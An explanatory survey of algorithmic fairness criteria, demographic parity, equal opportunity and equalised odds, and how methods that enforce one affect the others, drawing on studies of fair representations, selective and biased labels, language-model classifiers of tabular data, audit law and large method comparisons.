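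A method that does not use the labels also cannot aim at equal opportunity. Suppose it produces a marginally invariant representation, and a classifier built on it accepts half of each group. If the people accepted are exactly those who merit acceptance, both groups have a true positive rate of 100%. But if the people who merit acceptance in one group are exactly those the classifier rejects, that group's true positive rate is zero. The method has the same inputs in both cases, so it produces the same representation. Only a representation that is identical for everyone would guarantee equal true positive rates whatever the labels are. Kairouz and colleagues guarantee demographic parity for unknown tasks with their published representations, but note that equalised odds requires a specific label.

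Methods that also use the label when removing group information can target the other criteria. Zhao and colleagues train two adversaries to predict group membership, one on people with positive labels and one on people with negative labels. They train the encoder to make both predictions fail, which pushes the representation towards class-conditional invariance, meaning the same distribution across groups within each label class. Keeping only the adversary for positive labels would target equal opportunity.

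*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025) presents FREM, a distribution-matching method for attributes such as age, where few people share exactly the same value. For each person, FREM estimates how representations are distributed at that age by giving more weight to people of similar ages. It then uses MMD to compare this distribution with the distribution for everyone, and adds the average discrepancy to the training loss. This version aims at demographic parity. The equal opportunity version makes the same comparison only among people with positive labels.

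Matching the groups' representations only among people whose true label is positive does not constrain false positive rates, so it does not determine the gap in positive rates between groups. Like other corrections for equal opportunity, it also uses fewer examples.

### Why balanced data hide the difference

Elazar and Goldberg built datasets with equal numbers of every combination of label and group. They state that on such data, a representation that reveals nothing about the group guarantees demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity. The first claim is correct, but their proof of the second contains an error. When half of each group has a positive label, equal positive rates mean that:

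TPR₀ + FPR₀ = TPR₁ + FPR₁

Elazar and Goldberg conclude that the true positive rates and the false positive rates must each be equal across groups. But two sums can be equal without their terms being equal. In Rivas and Frank's example, the positive rates match but the true positive rates are 100% and 0%. Elazar and Goldberg derive equal opportunity from equalised odds, so their claim about equal opportunity fails as well.

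The implication does hold in the other direction. A group's distribution of representations is a mixture of two distributions, one for each label:

distribution in group a = base rate × distribution among Y = 1 + (1 − base rate) × distribution among Y = 0

When groups have equal base rates, a representation with the same distribution across groups within each label (class-conditional invariance) also has the same overall distribution across groups (marginal invariance). A single representation can therefore satisfy both criteria. On balanced data, a method that aims at demographic parity may also do well on equal opportunity, so the developer has no reason to notice that it targets only one of them. The criteria conflict when the developer applies the model to groups of applicants with unequal base rates.

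Balance also changes what a probe measures. In another experiment, Elazar and Goldberg made dialect predictive of mood in the training tweets, with an 80/20 split within each mood. They still trained and tested the probe on balanced tweets, so that it could not guess the dialect from the mood. The probe recovered dialect with 73.5% accuracy without adversarial training and 60.6% with it. On unbalanced tweets, a probe could have predicted dialect well from a representation that contained only the mood.

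### Both gaps in seven tasks

Parikh and colleagues compared the two kinds of invariance. Five tasks use tabular data: Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census (predicting high-level occupations), Communities and Crime (predicting high violent crime in US communities) and Taiwanese credit records (predicting default).

The other two use chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The groups are women and men, except in COMPAS, which compares white and black defendants, and Communities and Crime, which compares places with smaller and larger black populations.

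To vary the base rates, Parikh and colleagues deleted positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. In the main comparison they deleted half, which lowered women's base rate in the Adult dataset from 11% to 6%, compared with 31% for men. For the tabular tasks they also tested equal base rates, the original base rates, and deleting three quarters of the positive examples from that group.

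Parikh and colleagues first tried adversarial removal on the X-rays, but probes still recovered sex with an AUROC of about 0.95. The adversaries that took the label into account left larger equalised-odds gaps than the ordinary ones, about 7 to 8 points against 3 to 4. When removal fails, its theoretical target is a poor guide to the result. They therefore based the main comparison on fair normalising flows, which removed much more of the information about sex. The table gives their averages over three training runs, with both gaps in percentage points.

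| Task | Base rates | Positive rate gap: no removal | Marginal | Class-conditional | Equalised-odds gap: no removal | Marginal | Class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6% / 31% | 40 | 4 | 17 | 28 | 40 | 8 |
| Dutch census | 20% / 62% | 30 | 1 | 27 | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| Communities and Crime | 15% / 69% | 43 | 5 | 40 | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Taiwanese credit | 12% / 25% | 7 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
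| COMPAS | 24% / 54% | 21 | 2 | 10 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Edema | 21% / 31% | 15 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Cardiomegaly | 9% / 16% | 13 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Marginal invariance nearly closed the positive rate gap in every task. It raised the equalised-odds gap in four tasks and lowered it in three. Class-conditional invariance lowered the positive rate gap in all seven tasks, but by only 3 points on the Dutch census and on Communities and Crime. It lowered the equalised-odds gap in every task except Communities and Crime.

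The earlier split of the demographic parity gap explains most of this pattern. If equalised odds held exactly, the remaining gap in positive rates would be the base-rate part, so the class-conditional column roughly estimates that part. On the Dutch census, the base-rate part accounts for about 27 of the original 30 points, so correcting for equalised odds could remove little of the gap. On edema, it accounts for only 5 of the 15 points.

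To reach demographic parity, a correction has to offset the base-rate part of the gap with differences in true and false positive rates that favour the other group. If the base-rate part stays about the same size, these new differences are smaller overall than the old ones only when that part is less than half of the original gap. It is less than half on COMPAS, edema and cardiomegaly, the three tasks where marginal invariance helped, and more than half on the Dutch census, Communities and Crime and the Taiwanese data, where marginal invariance hurt.

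Adult is the exception, since marginal invariance made equalised odds worse there even though the base-rate part was under half of the gap. This is probably because the scores became almost useless for women. Parikh and colleagues measured how steeply the true odds of a high income rise with the score, where a slope of 1 is ideal and 0 means no relationship. Marginal invariance cut women's slope from 0.96 to 0.06, while men's was 1.34. If the score can't separate high-earning women from other women, both receive positive decisions at about the same rate. If men and women also receive positive decisions at equal rates overall, high-earning women must have a lower true positive rate than high-earning men. The correction would have achieved demographic parity but left a large violation of equal opportunity.

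This has to be inferred because Parikh and colleagues report equalised odds but not equal opportunity separately. A rise in their measure could come from false positive rates alone, but a fall to almost zero requires true positive rates to be close between groups as well. The class-conditional results on the Taiwanese data and the X-rays are therefore good evidence for equal opportunity too.

Marginal invariance also reduced the AUROC of the predictions themselves by 0.07 to 0.19 on the tabular tasks, but only by about 0.01 on the X-rays. Class-conditional invariance reduced it by at most 0.03. On Adult, both widened the gap in precision between the groups, from 18 points to 49 with marginal invariance and to 40 with class-conditional invariance.

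### How far to trust these results

The increases in the equalised-odds gap depend heavily on the decision threshold. For the table above, Parikh and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on separate data. At the common default threshold of 0.5, marginal invariance lowered the equalised-odds gap on four of the five tabular tasks, including a fall from 39 points to 6 on Adult. Parikh and colleagues explain that at this threshold the corrected model gives very few positive decisions on Adult, COMPAS and the Taiwanese data, which shrinks every gap. They write that the harm persists on the Dutch census and on Communities and Crime, but in their figures the gap on the latter fell from 27 points to 19. The gap still rose only on the Dutch census, from 6 points to 22. The Dutch result also does not depend on the deleted examples, since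 marginal invariance left an equalised-odds gap of 27 points with the original base rates.

The strength of the removal also matters. On edema, marginal invariance at about half strength left an equalised-odds gap of 2 points and a positive rate gap of 7. At full strength, the gaps were 5 and 1. Cardiomegaly followed the same pattern. This looks like the overshoot that occurs with thresholds, but the gaps are absolute values, so they can't confirm that the equalised-odds gap changed sign. A developer who stopped at half strength would have had nearly the same equalised-odds gap as with class-conditional invariance.

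No representation was exactly invariant to group. After marginal removal, the best probes still predicted group with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular tasks and over 0.6 on the X-rays. Communities and Crime has only 400 test cases, and one combination of group and label has fewer than 80. The class-conditional gap of 28 points on that dataset has a standard deviation of 16 across the three runs, so the apparent increase is weak evidence of a real one.

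The class-conditional results also vary with the model's settings. Parikh and colleagues list individual runs whose equalised-odds gaps on Adult are between 41 and 48 points, far above the table's average of 8. These must be different models from those in the table, because probes could recover sex among people with the same label with an AUROC of about 0.8, compared with 0.55 for the table's models. Those runs had not achieved class-conditional invariance, so the guarantee of equalised odds did not apply to them.

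### What happens when base rates change

A model may be used on a population whose base rates differ from those in its training data. Suppose that only the number of people with each label in each group changes, and the distribution of features within each label and group stays the same. A fixed model then produces the same distribution of representations within each label and group as before. If these distributions matched across groups before the change, they still match, so class-conditional invariance and equalised odds still hold.

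Marginal invariance generally no longer holds when one group's base rate changes. Each group's marginal distribution is a mixture of the distributions for the two labels, weighted by the group's base rates, so a change in one group's base rate changes its mixture, which then no longer matches the other group's.

Parikh and colleagues tested this by training models on data with equal base rates and evaluating them on data with increasingly unequal ones. With marginal invariance, which aims at demographic parity, the positive rate gap grew from 2 points to 19. With class-conditional invariance, which aims at equalised odds, the positive rate gap grew more, from 1 point to 32, although the equalised-odds gap stayed small, at 5 points before and 3 after. A developer who needs equal positive rates would have to correct the model again after the base rates changed.

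The guarantee assumes that only the base rates change. Parikh and colleagues mention updated diagnostic criteria as a possible cause of such a change, but new criteria could also bring milder or unusual cases into the positive class, which would change the kind of people who have positive labels.

### Differences that the label does not record

Class-conditional matching treats people with the same label as interchangeable, but they may not be. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that tends to be more severe in one group. Suppose 20% of the men and 60% of the women who have the disease are severely ill. To match the two distributions, the encoder must give many severely ill women the same representations as mildly ill men. If it keeps patients in order of severity, only a third of the severely ill women get the same representations as severely ill men.

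A hospital that only wants to detect the disease may lose little by this. But if it later uses the same representation to decide who needs treatment first, the model will underestimate how ill many women are. Matching only people with positive labels, as Kong and colleagues do, has the same problem, because the difference in severity lies within that class. A label that records severity would let the method match patients at each level separately, though each level would have fewer patients to compare.

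Equal opportunity requires only one rate to match at one threshold, whereas an invariant representation makes the rates match for every decision rule built on it. Parikh and colleagues measured part of the performance lost to this stronger requirement on the Dutch data. AUROC was 0.81 when they made only the final score independent of sex, and 0.71 when they made the whole representation independent of it. The positive rate gap was below 1 point in both cases, but correcting only the score still left an equalised-odds gap of 26 points.

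A correction can also be too weak. In the same data, Parikh and colleagues equalised only the groups' average scores within each label, and the equalised-odds gap stayed between 5 and 8 points, about where it had started.

### No representation is fair for every population

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity in every population. For any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others, there is a type of person in one group whom it accepts and a type in the other group whom it rejects. In a population made up of only these two types, the two groups' acceptance rates are 100% and 0%. Only a representation that is the same for everyone rules this out.

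This is consistent with the guarantee that Kairouz and colleagues prove, which covers any later classifier in a fixed population, whereas Lechner and colleagues let the population change. The populations in their theorem can be extreme, so it does not show that ordinary changes will cause large gaps. But they argue that real populations change, since university applicants differ between programmes and years, and bank applicants differ between branches. A data owner who publishes a cleaned representation can't know whether it will still give demographic parity for the people others apply it to.

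Lechner and colleagues prove a similar result for equalised odds. Their result is consistent with the fact that class-conditional invariance still holds when only base rates change, because the populations they consider can also differ in which people make up each class.

Their other main theorem concerns a single population and two different labels, such as repaying a loan and staying in a job. If the groups have unequal base rates for at least one label, no representation can both allow perfect prediction of the two labels and guarantee equalised odds for both, whatever classifier someone builds on it. The proof uses each label's perfect classifier as a possible decision rule for the other label. If both rules satisfy equalised odds, the groups' base rates must be equal for both labels, which contradicts the assumption. A representation matched within one label can therefore lose its guarantee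 when someone uses it to predict another, even for the same people.

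## Why methods without reliable outcome labels cannot aim at equal opportunity

Some of the methods in the previous section ignore labels that the developer has, but in many applications the developer has no reliable labels.

A developer can calculate a positive rate from only each person's group and the decision. A true positive rate also requires knowing who merited a positive decision, including among the people turned down. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) therefore lists equal opportunity among the fairness measures that need labelled data and demographic parity among those that don't.

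Knowing each group's positive rate and base rate would not be enough to determine its true positive rate. In Bargh and colleagues' mortgage example, 200 of the 2,000 young workers would repay, but the 680 whom the bank preselects could include all or none of those 200.

Labels may be missing altogether, exist only for people who received a positive decision, or be wrong more often for one group.

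### No labels: language models that classify tabular data

A large language model can classify people without training on the task, which is useful when labelled data are scarce. The developer turns each person's record into text, adds instructions and sometimes a few examples, and asks for a prediction. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, tested four ways to make such predictions fairer between men and women. They aimed at demographic parity because they could measure it on unlabelled data, but they also reported equalised odds, so their results show how methods aimed at the first criterion affected the second.

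The researchers used Adult, German Credit and two tasks from the American Community Survey (ACS), predicting income and predicting public health coverage in New York. To imitate a developer with little data, they used only 50 labelled examples, and only to check accuracy. Fifty would be too few to estimate true positive rates. About a third of the people in Adult are women and 11% of those women are high earners, so a sample of 50 would contain about two high-earning women.

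The four methods work as follows:

- Prompt optimisation: a language model writes a one-sentence fairness instruction, receives the accuracy and positive rates that it produced, and writes a new one, for 100 rounds.
- Soft prompt tuning: training adjusts 50 of the prompt's internal vectors, with a penalty on the difference between the groups' predicted probabilities.
- Few-shot examples: the prompt includes similar people of the same sex, and the developer varies the share of positive examples separately for women and men.
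- Self-refinement: the model classifies 40 people at a time and, if the positive rates differ by more than 15 points, changes its decisions on borderline cases.

Soft prompt tuning and few-shot examples both need labels, so Cherepanova and colleagues used the model's own earlier predictions as substitutes. These substitutes can't be used to measure true positive rates, because the original model's predictions would match them exactly, giving a rate of 100% for both sexes.

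For each model, the table gives two ratios between the sexes, the first for positive rates and the second for equalised odds. A ratio of 1 means the corresponding criterion holds.

| Model and method | Adult | German Credit | ACS coverage | ACS income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no correction | 0.36 / 0.43 | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.26 | 0.86 / 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B, prompt optimisation | 0.55 / 0.77 | 0.90 / 0.68 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
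| Mistral 7B, few-shot examples | 0.93 / 0.68 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B, soft prompt | 0.90 / 0.62 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, no correction | 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.72 / 0.65 | 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.96 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, prompt optimisation | 0.95 / 0.61 | 0.94 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, few-shot examples | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.75 | 0.93 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.76 |
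| Llama 3 70B, no correction | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.84 / 0.99 |
| Llama 3 70B, self-refinement | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.92 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.64 | 0.87 / 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet, no correction | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet, self-refinement | 0.98 / 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.66 | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.90 / 0.88 |

The corrections brought the groups' positive rates closer together in 25 of the 28 comparisons, and equalised odds also improved in 18 of those 25. The results varied widely by task, as equalised odds improved in all 12 of those cases on Adult and ACS coverage but in only one of six on ACS income.

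The starting values probably explain the difference. On ACS income, the uncorrected models already had equalised-odds ratios of 0.89 or higher, so the gap in positive rates must have come largely from unequal base rates. Closing that gap required new differences in error rates. With few-shot examples, Mistral's positive-rate ratio rose from 0.86 to 0.99, while its equalised-odds ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59. Accuracy stayed at 76%, so a developer who checked only accuracy and positive rates would have missed the harm. Similarly, prompt optimisation lowered Llama 3 8B's equalised-odds ratio on Adult from 0.90 to 0.79.

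These ratios cover both true and false positive rates, so they don't isolate equal opportunity. They also don't show which sex has the higher rates, and in some few-shot settings women's positive rate rose above men's. The demographic parity figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Cherepanova and colleagues chose prompts using positive rates on the test data. They note that a developer with labelled data could adapt most of the methods to equalised odds, for instance by giving the model that writes the instructions true and false positive rates instead of positive rates.

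More recent methods rely less on the prompt. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) prompts a closed language model to predict both the label and the group, then trains a conventional fair classifier on the predictions. The method works with several fairness criteria, but aiming at equal opportunity still requires true labels in the training data. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that conventional machine learning methods consistently did better on tabular data than bias corrections for language models. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds fairness into the pretraining of models designed for tables. On 120 tasks from ACS data, these models improved demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds with competitive accuracy, but this doesn't show whether improving one criterion helped another.

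### Labels only for accepted people

A lender only finds out whether someone repays if it grants them the loan. Suppose the bank in the mortgage example lends to everyone it preselects and operates at point D from the section on base rates. Demographic parity holds there, and the true positive rates are 45% for experienced workers and 80% for young workers.

| | Experienced workers | Young workers |
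|---|---|---|
| Would repay, accepted | 900 | 160 |
| Would repay, turned down | 1,100 | 40 |
| True TPR | 45% | 80% |
| Repayers the bank knows about | 900 | 160 |
| Accepted, among those repayers | 900 | 160 |
| Measured TPR | 100% | 100% |

The bank knows who repaid only among the applicants it accepted, so the measured acceptance rate for repayers is 100% in each group and the 35-point gap appears to be zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that this happens whatever the true gap is. The measured false positive rates are also 100% in both groups, because the bank accepted every defaulter it knows about. A training penalty based on these records would have no gap to reduce. The paper leaves out demographic parity because a lender can measure it without the missing labels.

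One remedy is to estimate the missing labels. The lender trains a model on accepted applicants and uses it to predict which rejected applicants would have repaid. Errors in these predictions distort the result:

measured TPR = true TPR × actual number of repayers / estimated number of repayers

If the model predicted that 225 of the rejected experienced workers would have repaid, when the true number is 1,100, the measured rate for experienced workers would be 900 out of 1,125, or 80%. If the predictions for the young workers were correct, the measured gap would again be zero. A correction could therefore reduce the measured gap by relying on prediction errors, without treating anyone more fairly.

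The lender can reduce such errors by reweighting, which means giving more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones when it trains or tests the prediction model. This works only if every type of applicant has had some chance of acceptance. The lender may therefore have to accept some applicants it is unsure about to learn whether they repay.

Valdrighi and colleagues combine the three remedies in a method called SELLF. It keeps the measured gap below half the permitted gap, leaving the other half as a margin for prediction errors. It also discourages lending policies that separate accepted and rejected applicants too sharply.

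They tested SELLF in a simulation based on credit scores, in which a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default. A method that only maximised the lender's reward left a true positive rate gap of 38 points. Three methods that tried to limit the gap using accepted applicants' labels left gaps of 30 to 41 points. SELLF's gap was 3 points, compared with 5 for a reference method that had everyone's true label. But SELLF's total reward was 1,246, compared with 1,625 for the method that ignored fairness, both including a starting balance of 1,000. A version that always rejected the applicants it rated least suitable still kept the gap at about 5 points, so the method still worked with somewhat less exploration. However, the simulation is simple, and in practice exploration would leave some people with debts they can't repay.

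### Labels biased against one group

A complete set of labels can also be misleading. Suppose a company has two groups of 200 employees, with 100 qualified for promotion in each. Half of the qualified people in group B have taken career breaks, and managers wrongly recorded all 50 of them as unqualified. A model trained on these records recommends 80 of the 100 qualified people in group A. In group B, it recommends 40 of the 50 qualified people who had not taken a career break and 10 of the 50 who had taken one.

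| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified and recommended | 80 | 50 |
| True TPR | 80% | 50% |
| Recorded as qualified | 100 | 50 |
| Recorded as qualified and recommended | 80 | 40 |
| Measured TPR | 80% | 80% |

According to the records, the model satisfies equal opportunity exactly, but the true gap is 30 points. The company could detect the problem here by checking demographic parity. If the model recommends no unqualified people, its positive rates for the two groups are 40% and 25%, and the company can calculate them without the managers' records.

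The measured rate is wrong because the managers' errors depended on career breaks, which also affected the model's decisions. If the managers had overlooked 50 qualified people in group B at random, the model would have recommended about half of the remaining 50, and the measured rate would be close to the true 50%.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a formula for errors that are random among people with the same true label:

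measured TPR = share of recorded positives that are correct × TPR + share that are wrong × FPR

If managers overlook some qualified people but never record an unqualified person as qualified, the measured true positive rate equals the true one, because everyone recorded as qualified is qualified. Recording unqualified people as qualified does change the measured rate. For example, if the true positive rate is 80%, the false positive rate is 30% and a fifth of the people recorded as qualified are not, the measured rate is 70%.

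### How label bias affects trained models

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues measured how biased training data affect models without fairness correction (*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025). In one set of experiments, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, and in another, they removed members of that group from the training data. They tested every model on data they had not altered, though these could still contain bias from the original collection.

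The table gives the true positive rate gap in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. A positive gap means the advantaged group has the higher rate.

| Data and groups | Unaltered | 20% of positives changed | 80% of positives changed | Group absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 8 | 21 | 52 | 21 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 43 | 62 | 29 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 21 | 21 | 16 |
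| Communities and Crime, race | 33 | 39 | 62 | 28 |
| Folktables employment, race | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| German Credit, age | 7 | 10 | 22 | 6 |
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 9 | 40 | 6 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin type | 9 | 16 | 21 | 11 |

Changing labels usually did far more harm than removing people. Even when the disadvantaged group was entirely removed, the gap grew significantly in only two of the eight cases, and with marital status it shrank. Results varied widely between runs on German Credit and on Communities and Crime, so the smaller changes on those datasets are uncertain.

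Biased labels widened the gap most where other features revealed a person's group. On the NIH X-rays, a classifier could identify the group almost perfectly, and the gap grew from 1 point to 40. On COMPAS and Folktables, where the group was much harder to identify, the gap barely changed. On Folktables, the biased labels lowered the true positive rates of both groups, because the model had little information to tell them apart and so applied the negative labels to both. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most closely related to the group, the biased labels affected the gap less.

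Label bias also increased the gap in positive rates, so someone without trustworthy labels might have noticed a problem. Collecting more data from a group doesn't necessarily help when its labels are biased. When 20% of the positive labels were changed, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight cases, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

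### When equal opportunity can correct biased labels

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked whether a fairness constraint could make a classifier more accurate by counteracting bias in its training data. They prove that an equal opportunity constraint can do so under these assumptions:

- The most accurate classifier for each group accepts the same share of both groups and has the same error rate, η, below one half. Its errors are random, so the groups' true base rates are also equal.
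- The advantaged group's data are accurate. The disadvantaged group makes up a share r of the population. Each of its positive examples stays in the data with probability β₊ and each negative one with probability β₋, and a share ν of the remaining positives receive negative labels. All of this happens at random among people with the same true label.
- Training has unlimited data, can use group membership, and finds the classifier with the fewest errors on the recorded labels among those that satisfy the constraint.

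Training then finds the most accurate classifier for the true labels if both of these conditions hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

If the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and η is below 25%, the conditions hold for any amount of this kind of bias.

Suppose the disadvantaged group is a quarter of the population, η is 20%, no examples are missing, and half of the group's positive labels are recorded as negative. Of the group members the best classifier would accept, 80% are truly positive but only 40% are recorded as positive, so ordinary training would reject the whole group. Under equal opportunity, a classifier that rejected this whole group would also have to reject everyone with a positive label in the advantaged group, which is three times as large. This would cause more errors than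 it avoids. The left-hand sides of the two conditions are 0.40 and 0.65, so training under equal opportunity recovers the best classifier.

Equalised odds does not work when positive labels have been changed to negative. People with these wrong labels count as false positives if the best classifier accepts them, which makes the false positive rates appear unequal. Demographic parity fails when positive examples are missing. If half of each group is truly positive and half of one group's positive examples are missing, a perfect classifier accepts a third of the remaining examples in that group and half in the other.

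Blum and Stangl seem too pessimistic when they write that demographic parity has similar limitations if labels are wrong but no examples are missing. Changing a label does not change the classifier's decision, so the best classifier in their model still has equal positive rates across groups. Sharma and Deshpande derive conditions under which demographic parity also recovers this classifier. If the best classifier makes no errors on the true labels, it is enough for the disadvantaged group to be less than half of the population.

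The assumptions matter more than the amount of bias. In the promotion example, the managers' errors are not random and the model already satisfies equal opportunity on their records, so enforcing the constraint would leave the true 30-point gap unchanged. Equal base rates are also a strong assumption, but Blum and Stangl point out that some crimes occur at similar rates across groups despite large differences in arrest rates. Sharma and Deshpande note that if the same kind of bias affects the data repeatedly, recovery may be possible for only a limited number of rounds.

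### Demographic parity in audits and law

Auditors often can't obtain reliable labels, so they compare positive rates. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compares a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. According to Bargh and colleagues, Dutch researchers have used this approach to examine checks on student grants and the overrepresentation of minorities in the criminal justice system. A grant authority has the same problem as the bank, since it learns whether students were eligible only if it investigates them. Here, though, students don't want to be selected, and the authority doesn't know how many of the students it didn't check would have been cleared.

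The four-fifths rule also compares selection rates. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes it as the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States. An auditor can apply it without knowing how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

EU law allows more room for context. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) explains that indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, as when a company disadvantages women by hiring only people taller than 180 cm. A gap in positive rates can help to show such a disadvantage, but the company can defend the rule as a necessary and proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Conditional demographic disparity reflects this by comparing groups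 among people who share a relevant characteristic, such as a qualification. It doesn't need outcome labels, but it approximates equal opportunity only if that characteristic is a good indicator of merit.

Demographic parity is a better substitute when the true base rates are equal, as in the promotion example. Even then, a small gap in positive rates can hide a large gap in true positive rates. If the same group has the higher true and false positive rates, the rate equation gives this limit:

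gap in true positive rates ≤ gap in positive rates / base rate

With a base rate of 10%, two groups whose positive rates differ by 2 points can have true positive rates that differ by up to 20 points. The gap can be even larger if one group has the higher true positive rate and the other has the higher false positive rate.

When base rates differ, demographic parity is a poor substitute. In the mortgage example, point D would pass an audit of positive rates, but point B would fail it even though it satisfies equalised odds. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether base rates differ, and estimating them if necessary, before relying on demographic parity.

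An institution can get better evidence by following up a random sample of people regardless of the model's decision, but this can be expensive. If the true positive rate for young mortgage applicants is about 70%, measuring it with a standard error of 5 points takes about 84 repayers. Because only 10% of young applicants repay on time, the bank would have to lend to about 840 randomly chosen young applicants, and around 756 of them would not repay on time. A grant authority could get the same kind of information with some extra checks.

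## What comparisons of many methods found when the other criterion was measured

Large comparisons apply many corrections to the same datasets and report several fairness measures for each correction, whichever criterion it enforces. Researchers usually run them to find the best method, but the results can also show how enforcing one criterion affected the other.

### The same algorithm aimed at each criterion

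Islam and colleagues compared 18 variants of 13 methods, and tested three more in an appendix. The uncorrected model was logistic regression, and the datasets were Adult (income, by sex), COMPAS (reoffending, with black defendants compared to everyone else) and German Credit (credit risk, by sex). They conclude that every method improves the measure it targets but has unpredictable effects on other measures.

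Their appendix gives cross-validated averages for nine methods designed for demographic parity and six designed for equalised odds or equal opportunity. The table shows how often each set of methods improved the other criterion. For COMPAS, the positive label means that the person did not reoffend.

| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates (disadvantaged / advantaged group) | 11% / 32% | 49% / 61% | 65% / 71% |
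| Demographic parity methods that narrowed the TPR gap | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Demographic parity methods that widened it | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Equalised odds and equal opportunity methods that brought positive rates closer | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Enforcing equalised odds or equal opportunity improved demographic parity in 17 of 18 cases. Enforcing demographic parity narrowed the gap in true positive rates in 19 of 27 cases, but usually widened it on the Adult dataset.

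These methods differ in more than the criterion they target. Islam and colleagues made a cleaner comparison possible by running three algorithms with demographic parity as the target and again with equalised odds. The first is the reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues. The second, by Zafar and colleagues, limits the correlation between a person's group and their distance from the decision boundary. The third, by Thomas and colleagues, accepts a model only if its worst likely violation on new data is within a limit.

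In each cell below, the first number is the ratio of the lower positive rate to the higher one, so 1 means demographic parity. The second is the absolute gap in true positive rates, in percentage points. Islam and colleagues ran two demographic parity versions of Zafar's algorithm, and the table shows the one that puts fairness before accuracy.

| Algorithm and criterion | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
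|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.27 / 9 | 0.57 / 14 | 0.82 / 6 |
| Reductions, demographic parity | 0.90 / 29 | 0.98 / 4 | 0.99 / 1 |
| Reductions, equalised odds | 0.58 / 4 | 0.96 / 1 | 0.87 / 8 |
| Zafar, demographic parity | 0.95 / 19 | 0.99 / 0 | 0.99 / 4 |
| Zafar, equalised odds | 0.52 / 7 | 0.92 / 0 | 0.94 / 8 |
| Thomas, demographic parity | 0.98 / 12 | 1.00 / 4 | 0.99 / 2 |
| Thomas, equalised odds | 0.60 / 1 | 0.92 / 0 | 0.94 / 1 |

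On Adult, all three algorithms widened the gap in true positive rates when they enforced demographic parity. The other version of Zafar's algorithm also widened it, to 18 points. Enforcing equalised odds roughly doubled the ratio of positive rates but left it far below 1. On COMPAS, enforcing either criterion nearly satisfied the other.

Some of the COMPAS results come from models that barely distinguish between defendants and so satisfy both criteria trivially. The demographic parity version of Zafar's algorithm in the table gave the favourable decision to 94% of the defendants who did not reoffend, and its accuracy was 55%, about what treating everyone as low-risk would achieve. The results for the reductions approach are better evidence, because its accuracy fell only from 68% to 65% or 66%.

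### Why equalised odds helped more often

The rate equation predicts this asymmetry. Suppose the advantaged group leads by the same amount, g, in both true and false positive rates, and the difference in base rates adds a further b to its lead in positive rates. If b stays roughly constant, the corrections have these effects:

| Criterion enforced | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in positive rates |
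|---|---|---|
| None | g | g + b |
| Equalised odds | 0 | b |
| Demographic parity | −b | 0 |

Enforcing equalised odds always improves demographic parity here. The reverse is true only if differences in base rates account for less than half of the original gap in positive rates. Most of Parikh and colleagues' results followed the same pattern.

In Islam and colleagues' data, Adult and COMPAS fall on opposite sides of this limit. About a third of the people in Adult are women, so the rates in the appendix imply a gap of about 18 points between the uncorrected model's positive rates for men and women, of which about 10 came from base rates. On COMPAS, base rates account for only about 4 points, a small share of the gap.

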